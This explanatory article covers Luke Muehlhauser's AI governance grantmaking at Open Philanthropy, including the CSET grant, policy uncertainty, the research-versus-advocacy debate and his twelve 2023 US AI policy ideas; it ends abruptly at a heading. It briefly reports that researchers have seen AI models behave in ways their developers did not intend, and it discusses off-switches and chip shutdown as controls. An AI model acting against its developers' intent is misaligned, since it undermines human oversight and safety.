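# Luke Muehlhauser's leadership of AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy

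## From MIRI to Open Philanthropy, and what the grants paid for

Luke Muehlhauser leads grantmaking on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder and adviser called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. His team looks for people and organisations whose work on policy, law, institutions or expert advice might lower the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI, and recommends that donors fund it. Since 2018 he has investigated grants that launched a large Washington think tank, paid for AI seminars for policymakers and supported people starting careers in AI policy. He has publicly argued that it is hard to know which AI policies do more good than harm, but in 2023 he tentatively backed twelve policies for the United States.

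### From research to grantmaking

Muehlhauser came to philanthropy from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of very capable AI. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2015) recalled being reluctant to leave a research post when MIRI's board asked him to run the organisation in 2011. He would return to research at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, on 1 June 2015, and Nate Soares would succeed him at MIRI. He planned to keep supporting MIRI financially and as a close adviser.

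Open Philanthropy was still part of GiveWell at the time. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that the two organizations finished separating in 2017.

Muehlhauser's early work at Open Philanthropy ranged well beyond AI. According to Coefficient Giving's staff profile, *Luke Muehlhauser*, he was a research analyst and then a senior research analyst, working on the social sciences, global catastrophic risks, animal consciousness and forecasting. In 2017 he published a report on moral patienthood, or which beings matter morally for their own sake. Karnofsky counted it as progress on how Open Philanthropy should divide its money among causes. In 2018 Muehlhauser ran a recruiting drive from February to December that ended with five new research staff, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*.

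Neither Muehlhauser nor Open Philanthropy seems to have published the date he took charge of AI governance grants, but he most likely did so in 2018 or soon after. He has written that he was not leading the work in 2015, when the grants began. Two years later, Daniel Dewey (2017) described himself in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* as the Open Philanthropy programme officer in charge of AI risk as a whole. Muehlhauser investigated a grant to the Wilson Center, a Washington policy forum, which Open Philanthropy dates to July 2018, and a far larger one in January 2019, though he could have done so without running the programme. In July 2021, Muehlhauser (2021) stated in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that he led the work.

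### Who recommends and who pays

Open Philanthropy usually finds and assesses grants that someone else pays for. A staff member, called the grant investigator on its grant pages, looks into a proposal. If the organisation decides in favour, it recommends the grant to a donor. The largest donor it advises is Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so many grants appear in both organisations' records. "Open Philanthropy funded X" is common shorthand for this arrangement.

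In a forum discussion around the end of 2024, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog in *lukeprog's quick takes*, agreed that people should stop using the shorthand and added that his own team was still inconsistent about it. Another participant had estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, including for his team. The participant still put the share at roughly 95% for the organisation as a whole, but allowed that it could be substantially lower in AI governance. Muehlhauser gave no figure, so the share for his programme remains unknown. The share matters because Good Ventures does not want to fund everything his team might recommend.

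He also wrote that staff often disagree about which AI grants are good enough and have never settled a recommendation by majority vote. The investigator's name on a grant page therefore indicates who did the work more reliably than who made the decision.

### What the programme set out to fund

In 2020, Muehlhauser explained his priorities to a general audience in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He defined AI governance as the local and global norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that will affect what AI does to society. This definition includes companies and professional bodies as well as governments.

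Within that field he favoured work bearing on transformative AI, meaning software with at least as profound an effect on the world's course as the Industrial Revolution. The definition depends on the size of the effect, not the type of system, so a narrow system could qualify. Muehlhauser's worst-case example, which he hoped was very unlikely, was that the United States and Russia would use AI to automate key parts of nuclear command and control, and that this would become the main cause of an unintended large-scale nuclear war. He concentrated on stakes of this size because of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a main reason for choosing one action over another. Grantees did not need to be interested in transformative AI themselves.

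In a footnote, Muehlhauser listed 37 grants, going back to 2015, that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly to support AI governance. He guessed that governance work accounted for more than 90% of the money in 22 of them. The rest supported mixed work, including the 2017 grant to OpenAI, which Karnofsky put at $30 million. Muehlhauser guessed that governance accounted for between 35% and 90% of that grant. Seventeen of the 37 grants dated from 2020, so the programme was making grants much more often by then, even if many were small.

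He sorted the work into four kinds, beginning with research into how AI might develop and which "intermediate goals" would help. An intermediate goal, such as licensing large AI developers, is more specific than "reduce AI risk" but broader than a single project. His example of a grantee was the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford University. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support* records a $450,000 award to GovAI in May 2020, which GovAI planned to spend on visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. A committee set the amount by pooling its members' judgments, so the grant can't be credited to Muehlhauser alone. He investigated a $612,185 contract with the research organisation Rethink Priorities for work on AI governance, which Open Philanthropy hoped would inform its own grantmaking strategy.

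Muehlhauser was willing to fund research and advocacy for goals he already thought were good, though he had no concrete list of them because his expectations about their effects were still changing. His main example in 2020 was assurance, which means gaining high confidence that an AI system will behave as it should. Open Philanthropy first recommended $15,000 for the researcher Andrew Lohn to write a paper on how robust machine learning models are in safety-critical systems, and $30,751 to the RAND Corporation, a research institute, for Lohn's exploratory work on assurance methods. It also awarded a larger contract to the consultancy WestExec in February 2020. According to Open Philanthropy's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems*, it paid $540,000 for WestExec to produce and distribute a report on how the US Department of Defense could improve its testing and verification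 of deep learning systems. Muehlhauser was the investigator for all three.

A third strand, field-building, funded individuals. Open Philanthropy's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support* records $593,540 awarded in March 2020 for people who wanted to pursue or explore careers in AI policy. Muehlhauser also investigated this grant. Open Philanthropy later added a Technology Policy Fellowship, designed to be open to people who did not yet know much about policymaking.

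The remaining money went on training and advice for governments, companies and others with influence over AI. The Wilson Center's seminars are a modest example. Open Philanthropy first recommended $400,000 over two years, hoping to inform decisions in Washington and to find and strengthen influential experts. It renewed the support with $368,440 over another two years, then recommended $496,540 for more seminars, according to Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (June 2020)*. By January 2022 the grant had grown to $2,011,251 over two years, to train staffers of members of Congress and other policymakers, according to Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)*.

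### The $55 million bet on CSET

One grant for policy advice was much larger than the others. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a $55 million grant over five years for Georgetown University to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security. Muehlhauser was the grant investigator. For comparison, Karnofsky put the organisation's AI recommendations for all of 2017 at about $40 million.

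Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. If AI kept progressing quickly, demands for government action would grow, and a major funding decision or regulation could do great good or great harm depending on details nobody could foresee in 2019. It would help if officials had good advisers by then. Open Philanthropy also thought national security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority. Staying ahead does not prevent accidents, and a race to stay ahead might cause them. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency and was, in the funder's view, unusually attentive to such risks.

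Open Philanthropy listed several reservations about the CSET grant. The grant might be premature, since so little was known about advanced AI that useful advice might not yet exist. CSET might draw attention to AI and security and prompt regulation too early, which Open Philanthropy thought could be harmful at that time. Much also depended on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support if he left.

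Matheny did leave, and Open Philanthropy continued to support CSET, recommending another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years in August 2021. By the third grant, Dewey Murdick, previously CSET's director of data science, had become its director. The three grants total $101.92 million, consistent with the figure of more than $100 million on CSET's website.

### The Nunn-Lugar example and hits-based giving

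Grants like these can look far removed from reducing risk, and Muehlhauser began his 2020 post with a case where the link was unusually direct. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, over 600 metric tons of fissile material and more than a million people working at nuclear facilities. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, funded a task force on the danger. Ash Carter and others wrote a report for the task force on who would control the Soviet arsenal. Shortly before publication, they briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president had arranged. Nunn later spoke of the report's "astounding effect" on senators.

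Nunn and Lugar introduced a bill that year, which Carter helped draft. The resulting programme gave former Soviet states hundreds of millions of dollars and technical help to decommission their stockpiles. By 2013 it had eliminated more than 7,616 warheads, along with 926 intercontinental missiles and 498 missile sites.

Muehlhauser used this example only to show that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk. He did not mean that the risks from AI resemble those of loose nuclear weapons, or that aggressive arms control for AI was urgent. In a passage he quotes in a footnote, Carter and William Perry write that the two senators and their staff turned out, at the briefing, to be already working on a similar scheme. The foundations may therefore have strengthened and hastened a law that was coming anyway, in which case the return on the price of a report would still be good,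 but smaller than the story first suggests.

It is also a single example, chosen because it succeeded. Open Philanthropy's answer is hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts that most grants may achieve little because a few may achieve a great deal. Karnofsky gave the standard example at a 2017 event, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript, *SF research event 2017-12-4 Open Phil half* (2018). The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on improved crops that many people credit with starting the green revolution and saving more than a billion people from starvation. A funder could try ten projects like that, see nine fail, and still be pleased with the result.

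Muehlhauser illustrated the same idea with a $1 million grant that has a 60% chance of achieving roughly nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Accounting for the likely failure, its expected value is (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. The expected value is lower if a grant might also do harm, a problem he encountered more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other fields. He conceded that the programme might never fund anything as effective as the work behind the Nunn-Lugar Act.

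### Later grants and the 2026 handover

After Matheny became president of RAND, Open Philanthropy made a series of gifts to RAND for him to spend at his discretion. The first, of $5.5 million, launched a training programme in technology policy and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* records the next, of $2.5 million, which Muehlhauser recommended and which went to the same two initiatives. According to Open Philanthropy, Trevor Levin, a member of Muehlhauser's team, recommended a later gift of $6 million, which Matheny assigned to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, which reproduces grant records, lists another $10 million that Levin recommended in September 2025, this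 time for a named project on testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

Other awards from about this period included $580,236 to Good Ancestors for policy advocacy in Australia. Open Philanthropy also recommended $3 million to the Center for Responsible Innovation for work that includes AI policy research, and $636,000 to the Tony Blair Institute for papers, roundtables and policy briefings on AI governance. It named no investigator for these grants, so they show the range of its AI policy funding but not who chose them.

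The organisation continued to invite applications under its new name. The listing for its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance gave a deadline of 25 January 2026 and a typical grant of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Individuals and organisations anywhere in the world could apply, for projects ranging from law and international coordination to technical work on governance. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, which was expected to take less than an hour.

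Muehlhauser wanted his staff to spend much of their time on "active grantmaking", in which they identify a gap, sketch an organisation or project that would fill it, and then look for a founder. Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog, he contrasted this with "opportunistic grantmaking", which means responding to whatever arrives. He expected most of the extra staff time from a hiring round then under way, at least on his own team, to go into active grantmaking and into strategy for areas such as information security. Active grantmaking takes far more time and knowledge per grant. It also makes the funder partly responsible for the design of what it funds, whereas before it had mostly chosen among other people's plans.

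In July 2026 Muehlhauser gave up a large part of the portfolio. Caleb Watney became Coefficient Giving's first managing director of public policy, in charge of US AI policy, government relations and a fund for economic growth. He had been co-founder and co-chief executive of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had supported from early on. Watney, too, talked of building institutions that do not exist yet. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) presents the change as one Muehlhauser wanted, saying he helped recruit Watney to take US AI policy "off his plate". Muehlhauser renamed his own team "AI Governance & International Policy". His team may still make some US grants, but the plan is for Watney to take over all of them eventually.

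### Evidence of results

There seems to be no published evaluation of what the AI governance grants achieved. Open Philanthropy completed an internal review of its AI grants in 2017, and Karnofsky thought it might release a summary, but it does not appear to have done so. In his review of 2018, he saw "hints of impact" in criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, the causes with the most mature giving and the most near-term goals. He made no such claim for AI, which was reasonable so early on because he expected most grants to take several years to show any effect. Open Philanthropy was then only starting to build a function that could check its programme teams' reviews of their own work.

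Most of the favourable testimony comes from people with a stake in the grants' success. Murdick, who ran CSET, told a reporter that the centre's first funding had been "basically a risk" and that it was working. When Coefficient Giving announced that it had hired the Institute for Progress's co-founder, it praised the institute's "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact", meaning policy changes that would not have happened without the institute. It gave no examples. The grant pages mostly cover why a grant looked promising at the time, so they are little help in judging results. The investigator and the grantee both reviewed many of these pages before publication.

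Muehlhauser's own claims are more modest. His *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* lists work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI, including the Wilson Center seminars and CSET's analysis of semiconductor supply chains. The list also includes work unconnected to his programme's funding, such as data on the AI workforce from MacroPolo, which does not appear among his 37 grants. In a footnote, he added that each item had presumably helped "by only a very small amount", and that some doubt usually remained about whether it had helped at all.

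In a personal comment on the forum, he has since pointed to larger achievements by the field, including the network of government AI safety institutes, companies' own safety policies, the draft EU code of practice for general-purpose AI and export controls on chips. He credited most of the concrete progress on worst-case AI risks to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly out of public view. If he is right, much of that work would be hard for an outsider to trace. He did not say which of those people his programme had supported.

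## Why it was hard to know which policies would help

By 2020 Muehlhauser had money to recommend and a clear purpose for it, but he did not think he knew which AI policies deserved support. In his post for Open Philanthropy on AI governance grants, he explained that a funder cannot directly bring about a good outcome from transformative AI, so it has to pick intermediate goals and trust that achieving them will help. He could not tell whether achieving many of the proposed goals would help, so he put research, people and institutions first.

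A campaign for a law can fail and waste the donor's money. Muehlhauser was also unsure whether some laws would do good or harm if they passed. He called this "sign uncertainty", because the effect could be positive or negative.

### Two goals that could go either way

Muehlhauser's first example was tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe. It might make a catastrophe less likely by forcing developers there to take more care, but it might also hold them back and give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperating. The overall effect would depend on how much development moved elsewhere and how much safer the rest became.

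He also considered speeding up AI development in general. Faster economic growth could lead to more "positive-sum" politics, in which groups gain together instead of at each other's expense. But faster progress would leave less time to develop, test and deploy the technical and political measures that transformative AI might require. The same arguments apply in reverse to slowing AI down.

Muehlhauser did not estimate the size of any of these effects. Two plausible stories show that a goal could backfire, but they are a weak reason to avoid the goal if one effect is much larger than the other.

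### What a chance of harm does to a grant

Muehlhauser used some simple arithmetic to show why this matters to a funder. With no risk of harm, his example of a $1 million grant was worth 40 units of benefit, or $25,000 a unit. He then changed the odds to a 40% chance of no effect, a 40% chance of 100 units of benefit and a 20% chance of 100 units of harm:

(0.4 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) + (0.2 × −100) = 20 units

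Each unit now costs $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but it is worth half as much as before. The table below shows what happens as the chance of harm rises while the chance of benefit stays at 40%. The first two rows use Muehlhauser's figures and the others extend them.

| Chance of 100 units of harm | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
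| 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |
| 30% | 10 units | $100,000 |
| 40% | 0 units | No price is low enough |

Suppose a funder will pay at most $40,000 for a unit of benefit. It would make the grant if there were no chance of harm, but not if the chance were 20%. The $40,000 is invented, because in 2021 Open Philanthropy was still working out its bar for grants aimed at the far future. If a proposal fell below the bar, Muehlhauser preferred to recommend the money for something else or save it for later.

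The same numbers are a reason to fund research. If a funder could reliably learn from a study which grants would do harm, it could decline those grants and recover the lost 20 units. But it was far from certain that researchers could answer that question.

People and institutions can do harm too. Open Philanthropy had worried that CSET might prompt regulation too early. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the AI safety centre Constellation, says that bringing more AI experts into the US government could make bad regulation more likely or help the executive branch concentrate power, though he considers this a minor drawback. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do.) Comparing the expected benefits and harms therefore doesn't favour training people over promoting policies. The better argument for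 people and institutions is that they can change course as they learn more, while a law may be hard to undo.

### The three bottlenecks of 2021

In July 2021 Muehlhauser described the problem in more detail for readers familiar with effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources. He said the views were his own and not necessarily his employer's. He wrote that since about 2015 Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good AI governance grants to spend money as quickly as it wanted, which he blamed on three bottlenecks.

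The first reason was a shortage of people. Muehlhauser guessed that only a few thousand people in the world would call themselves primarily longtermist. He based this on an estimate of about 6,500 active effective altruists and a 2019 survey in which 40% of respondents named the long-term future as their top cause. For comparison, the United States had about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters. Fewer still had the skills and experience to work on AI governance, so most of the grants supported people who, as far as he knew, did not share his outlook.

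That would matter less if a funder knew which goals to pursue, since it could pay anyone who was good at pursuing them. But Open Philanthropy lacked strategic clarity, meaning it did not know well enough which intermediate goals were worth pursuing. It also had trouble handing the question to outside researchers. People who are not thinking about the far future tend to approach such questions differently, and in a minority of cases the research might be dangerous to share.

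These problems made one another worse. Muehlhauser needed research to identify good goals, but few people could do it, and he could not easily hire others to do it instead.

Over the previous few years, Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field. He reported "very little consensus" on which ones were even good on balance. They also disagreed on more basic questions, such as whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects). He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, partly because more people had joined the field and brought more opinions.

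Open Philanthropy did not require experts to agree before it spent heavily on a goal, but Muehlhauser took their disagreement as a sign that the underlying questions were hard to settle, and harder than those in its work on pandemics. The discussions were private, so outsiders cannot check his account.

### Preparing for an "AI crunch time"

Muehlhauser advised longtermists to prepare for a time when the right policies would be clearer. They could choose jobs that taught them useful skills and showed them what they were good at, and build credibility through years of work in government or industry. If good ideas for governing AI emerged later, these people might be able to get them adopted.

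Muehlhauser thought it might be especially valuable to prepare for an "AI crunch time", a period of 1 to 20 years in which people might make the decisions that most affect how transformative AI turns out. He guessed that if this period came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He expected many of the key decisions to come from technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, and from leading AI companies with a great deal of computing power, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. He thought a few semiconductor firms might matter as well.

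Muehlhauser said he would not argue for these guesses in the post. The range greatly affects the advice. Someone who started a career in 2021 would have had four years to prepare if the crunch began in 2025, and almost four decades if it began in 2060. He also warned that many of the most important decisions might come before the crunch.

He was less encouraging about trying to work out the right goals directly. Several people, including him, had tried, and he was not sure their work had given the field much more clarity. He recommended that most people first study widely, talk to veterans and work in a government or a leading AI company.

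### Asking the experts

Open Philanthropy later commissioned a more systematic attempt from Rethink Priorities. MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) reported in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* that their team sent questions in October and November 2022 to 229 people it believed knew the subject well, and 107 (47%) replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible intermediate goals and suggested others. They also described their "theory of victory", a high-level plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI and get good long-term results. The last questions covered the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive.

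The announcement does not include any of the answers. Rethink Priorities put a summary in an online folder and set conditions on sharing its contents. Readers at first had to request access, but in July 2023 MichaelA opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because of a changed view of the risks and benefits. The conditions on sharing remained in place.

The survey also dated quickly. A member of the Rethink Priorities team later regretted that it came just before ChatGPT opened up new opportunities for policy, and expected readers to notice some odd omissions. A funder can use this kind of survey to learn which goals informed people like, but not whether those goals would work.

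Experts have agreed much more readily on what AI companies should do. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety and governance practices, including testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders audit models. All but one of the practices had majority support. This is consistent with Muehlhauser's report, because someone can want companies to test their models and still be unsure whether AI should advance faster or slower, or whether a law requiring the tests would push development abroad.

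Another approach is to look for goals that make sense under many assumptions. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compared nine broad plans for a world with powerful AI. Better cybersecurity at AI companies looked desirable under almost all of them. A larger American lead over China looked less valuable under plans that try to preserve an international balance of power.

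Marsh has doubts even about security. Data centres that could withstand attacks by foreign states would make AI models much harder to steal, but they might also hide AI progress from outsiders and make a secret leap in capabilities more likely. He is similarly unsure about export controls on AI chips, which deny China computing power but also encourage smuggling and give China a reason to build its own chip industry. He is more confident about proposals for a congressional committee on AGI and for a chip policy that would help countries verify an international agreement.

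### Was the question too hard, or just neglected?

A forum user called weeatquince disagreed with Muehlhauser's account the day after he published it. Weeatquince expected a serious attempt to set intermediate goals to include lists of options, scenario planning and exercises to build consensus, but had seen very little of this. Staff at several research organisations, including GovAI and CSET, had said that nobody was working on it.

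Weeatquince also thought the work was fairly easy. In Weeatquince's view, one sensible goal was to make sure people with influence over AI could make good decisions at a critical time. This led to specific policies, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software.

Muehlhauser agreed that little such work was under way at any given time. But he said people had done a fair amount over the years without publishing it, and that it had usually failed to convince people who did not already lean towards its conclusions. There was no consensus even on making governments better informed about AI policy, which some people thought would be harmful and others thought would not matter much.

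The reply is hard to assess because the work is not public. The failure of private papers to persuade a small circle is weak evidence that the question is too hard, and publishing them would have let more people find the mistakes. Muehlhauser was also already pursuing a goal much like the one weeatquince proposed, since his programme paid for policy seminars and advice to officials. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a more recent paper, gives some support to weeatquince's claim of neglect. It finds much less work on theories of victory than on the threats, and recommends the kind of scenario planning weeatquince had looked for.

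### The dispute over research and advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), thought "radical uncertainty" made sense only at the very beginning of a field, and that funders should now firmly support basic AI regulation. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Green-Lowe (2025) cited Muehlhauser's doubts from 2021 and noted that Muehlhauser had since tentatively backed some policies. At a minimum, Green-Lowe wanted developers to be required to get a second opinion, for example from an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model.

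He estimated that the policies CAIP favoured would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion. He weighed this against a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, which would be worth $1 trillion if each life is valued at $1 million. But this assumes that the policies could not also make a catastrophe more likely, and Muehlhauser was concerned that they could. If they had an equal 0.1% chance of causing one on the same scale, the expected harm would cancel out the benefit.

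Green-Lowe therefore spent much of the post arguing that regulation was unlikely to backfire. AI companies already pay a great deal to stay in places like Silicon Valley, he wrote, so they would hardly move abroad to escape modest rules. Commenters pointed out that a company could stay where it was while investment in new data centres went elsewhere, and that American cloud companies might offer Chinese models if training their own became too difficult. Someone defending regulation replied that the United States might lose a little influence, but that this was worth it for a lower risk of catastrophe.

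Green-Lowe also complained that US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, when it should have more advocates than researchers. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates. The ratio is approximate because he sometimes had to guess how people divided their time, and he did not publish the list of names. He argued that research changes policy mainly by making advocates more effective, so more research achieves little when there are few advocates to use it.

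As a result, Green-Lowe wrote, good ideas were going unused, and he listed eleven of them. One was GovAI's 2020 proposal that AI companies commit in advance to sharing most of the profits from transformative AI. As far as he knew, nobody had drafted a clause that a company could adopt.

One reader replied that a field should propose many more policies than it drafts, because some will turn out to be impractical or harmful. In self-described "hot takes", the reader said that only four of the eleven policies seemed clearly good, and could not tell whether three others, including compulsory insurance for AI developers, would do good or harm. Green-Lowe agreed that some filtering was necessary, but objected to spending five or ten times as long on proposing ideas as on drafting them.

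He also had a stake in the outcome. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he described the first post in his series as partly a fundraiser for CAIP.

Muehlhauser does not seem to have answered Green-Lowe directly. In a later personal comment, posting as lukeprog, he called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He wrote that if people believe superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would kill everyone, they should make their case "loudly and repeatedly". But he thought public argument could achieve only a limited amount while the evidence for the risks and the remedies was so unclear.

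Although he was uncertain about remedies, he wrote in the same comment that, on his own reading of the arguments since 2010, superintelligence built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He was more agnostic when he gave weight to other people's views.

By 2026 many leaders in AI safety wanted more advocacy too. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* reports the views of 59 people before a summit that February. When asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, they most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and advocacy aimed at companies. Only 15% chose technical safety research. Critics objected that the invitations favoured people with similar views, and the answers are not evidence that advocacy works.

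### What was still uncertain in 2025

In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen returned to Muehlhauser's doubts in Open Philanthropy's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They quoted his examples of regulation and faster development to explain why the early grants had gone to research, institutions and training. They also defended funding people who disagreed with one another. Open Philanthropy had supported the groups behind two papers that suggested opposite answers to whether language models make biological attacks easier.

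Berger and Oehlsen thought much had changed since 2020. AI had advanced quickly, the heads of leading companies had publicly acknowledged the risk of catastrophe, and researchers had seen models behave in ways their developers did not intend. Berger and Oehlsen were now willing to take some positions. They wanted democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI, and they saw value in proposals such as California's SB 53, which would require large developers to adopt certain safety and security practices.

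They still saw "substantial uncertainty and expert disagreement" about the future of AI, including how quickly it would progress and how different policies might affect its risks and benefits. They therefore planned to try different approaches and adjust as they learned.

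## The twelve policy ideas of 2023

In April 2023, Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, a list of twelve policy goals that he thought would improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI (Muehlhauser, 2023). He recalled his doubts of two years earlier and wrote that much had changed since, but he did not say which changes had persuaded him.

In the post, Muehlhauser saw the United States' October 2022 restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment as an example of how one country could act first and then persuade others to join it. Experts had begun drafting the details of most of the policies on his list. Recent advances in AI had prompted many people to ask him for ideas, and he thought politics could shift quickly, as it had before.

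He added another reason the day after publication. He believed the US generally regulates too much and most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation, but he thought ambitious regulation was justified when half of the experts on a technology saw a reasonable chance of an "extremely bad" result such as human extinction. The post now refers to half of the experts who answered a survey. Lizka's copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)* (2023), lacks that qualification, so he probably added it later. The qualification weakens his point a little, since worried experts may have been more likely to reply.

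Muehlhauser wrote that the opinions were his own and not those of Open Philanthropy or Anthropic, the AI company on whose board he then sat. None of the ideas was original to him, had received enough scrutiny, or was detailed enough to put into practice immediately. Any of them might do harm, even if his general view of the risk was right. He left out most of his reasoning and wrote that the post "isn't intended to (and shouldn't) convince anyone".

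Muehlhauser called the twelve ideas guesses about what would reduce existential risk "in expectation". He was still unsure whether each policy would help or harm, but his best guess for each was that it would help.

### Controls on models and chips

Four of the ideas would help the government see and limit who can build the most capable AI. One is to control exports of frontier models to any country, to limit the spread of the most dangerous ones. Muehlhauser suggested defining frontier models by their capabilities or, more simply, by the computing power used to train them, for example as much as $1 billion could buy in 2023. He would also restrict some access through APIs, which let outside software send requests to a model, because someone could collect a large model's answers and use them to train a smaller model to perform about as well.

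He also wanted to require security features on the most advanced chips. These could help the government check that owners were obeying export controls and domestic rules, limit the connections that let many chips work together, or shut chips down remotely in an emergency. Manufacturers could add some features to chips already in use by updating their built-in software, but features in the silicon would be harder to tamper with.

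Under one of the other two controls, the government would track advanced chips and require a licence to gather enough of them to train a frontier model. Under the other, developers would need a separate licence to build the model.

Several of these policies would do little without the others. Muehlhauser thought that rules requiring frontier developers to protect their models from theft would be hard to implement without tracking and licensing developers, because inspectors cannot check a company they do not know about. But a company could evade the developer licence by training its model on undeclared chips, so the government would need to track chips too. A legislature that passed only the popular ideas, such as the security rules without the licences, might therefore achieve very little.

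### Duties on developers

The security rules would cover computer networks, buildings and staff, and would apply while a model was still in training. Muehlhauser again aimed to stop dangerous models from spreading, this time through theft or leaks. He also wanted especially strict safety testing of frontier models, with an independent auditor carrying out some of it. A developer might miss a danger or play it down in its own tests, and it has a commercial reason to release the model.

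Incident reporting would help regulators learn from harm and near misses once a model was in use. Muehlhauser compared it to the reporting rules for aviation accidents and data breaches. Regulators could keep many reports confidential, which might make companies more willing to disclose embarrassing mistakes.

He also wanted the law to clarify when AI developers are liable for harm, especially physical or financial harm, including harm from careless security. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to spend more on preventing it. He thought a new liability framework should deal in particular with models that carry out actions rather than only produce text.

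### Public funding and enabling measures

Two of the ideas were for the government to fund research. One covered alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), interpretability (understanding how AI systems work inside) and methods for evaluating AI systems. Muehlhauser warned that if the government defined these fields too loosely, the money could make AI more capable faster than it made AI safer. The other covered defensive information security, which he thought would help even if the government funded it very broadly.

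He also proposed a narrow exemption from antitrust law, so that competing developers could work together on safety and security without fear of prosecution. If the exemption were too wide, developers could use it to limit competition. Congress had already passed a similar exemption in 2015, which lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, according to Roll Call.

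The last idea was an emergency "off switch" for large computing clusters and training runs. Muehlhauser suggested a power cutoff with no network connection, which he believed most data centres did not have. He cited a fire that destroyed a data centre in Strasbourg, where the lack of a cutoff had made things worse. Remote shutdown through the chips was another option, but a cyberattack could disable it.

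### The five options he left out

In a footnote, Muehlhauser discussed five kinds of policy he had deliberately left off the list. He saw benefits and drawbacks in the existing export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, but thought some of his own ideas might depend on them. The equipment controls helped keep advanced chipmaking in a single supply chain, where governments could later add security features and tracking.

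He did not prioritize laws whose only benefit would be to slow AI down, such as one that stopped developers from relying on "fair use", an exception to copyright, when they train language models. Such laws might gain time, but he cared more about being able to slow AI during the most dangerous period, which he thought lay in the future. Most of his twelve ideas would help to slow AI then and also reduce the risks directly.

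Muehlhauser thought the world needed global regulation but had not seen a proposal for a new treaty or institution that he expected to be both feasible and effective. He guessed that a national research cloud would be unhelpful because, by giving more researchers access to computing power, it would speed up AI research in general and let more people train dangerously large models.

The fifth option was to boost the US industry, for example by subsidising chip factories or funding AI research. He had weakly favoured this a year earlier, but by April 2023 new analyses had made him weakly against it, partly because it would probably bring powerful AI sooner. He said more analysis could change his mind again.

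This can happen easily. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a stronger US industry does 10 units of good and having less time to prepare does 9 units of harm. The subsidies are then worth +1. If a new study raises the estimate of harm to 11, they are worth −1, so a rise of less than a quarter in one estimate has turned a helpful policy into a harmful one. A funder that had paid for a campaign in favour of subsidies in 2022 would, on Muehlhauser's revised view, have done slight harm.

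He was unsure whether skilled immigration should count as an exception. It moves talented people between countries without creating more of them, but they might speed up AI more in the United States than they would have elsewhere.

### Tyler Cowen's objections

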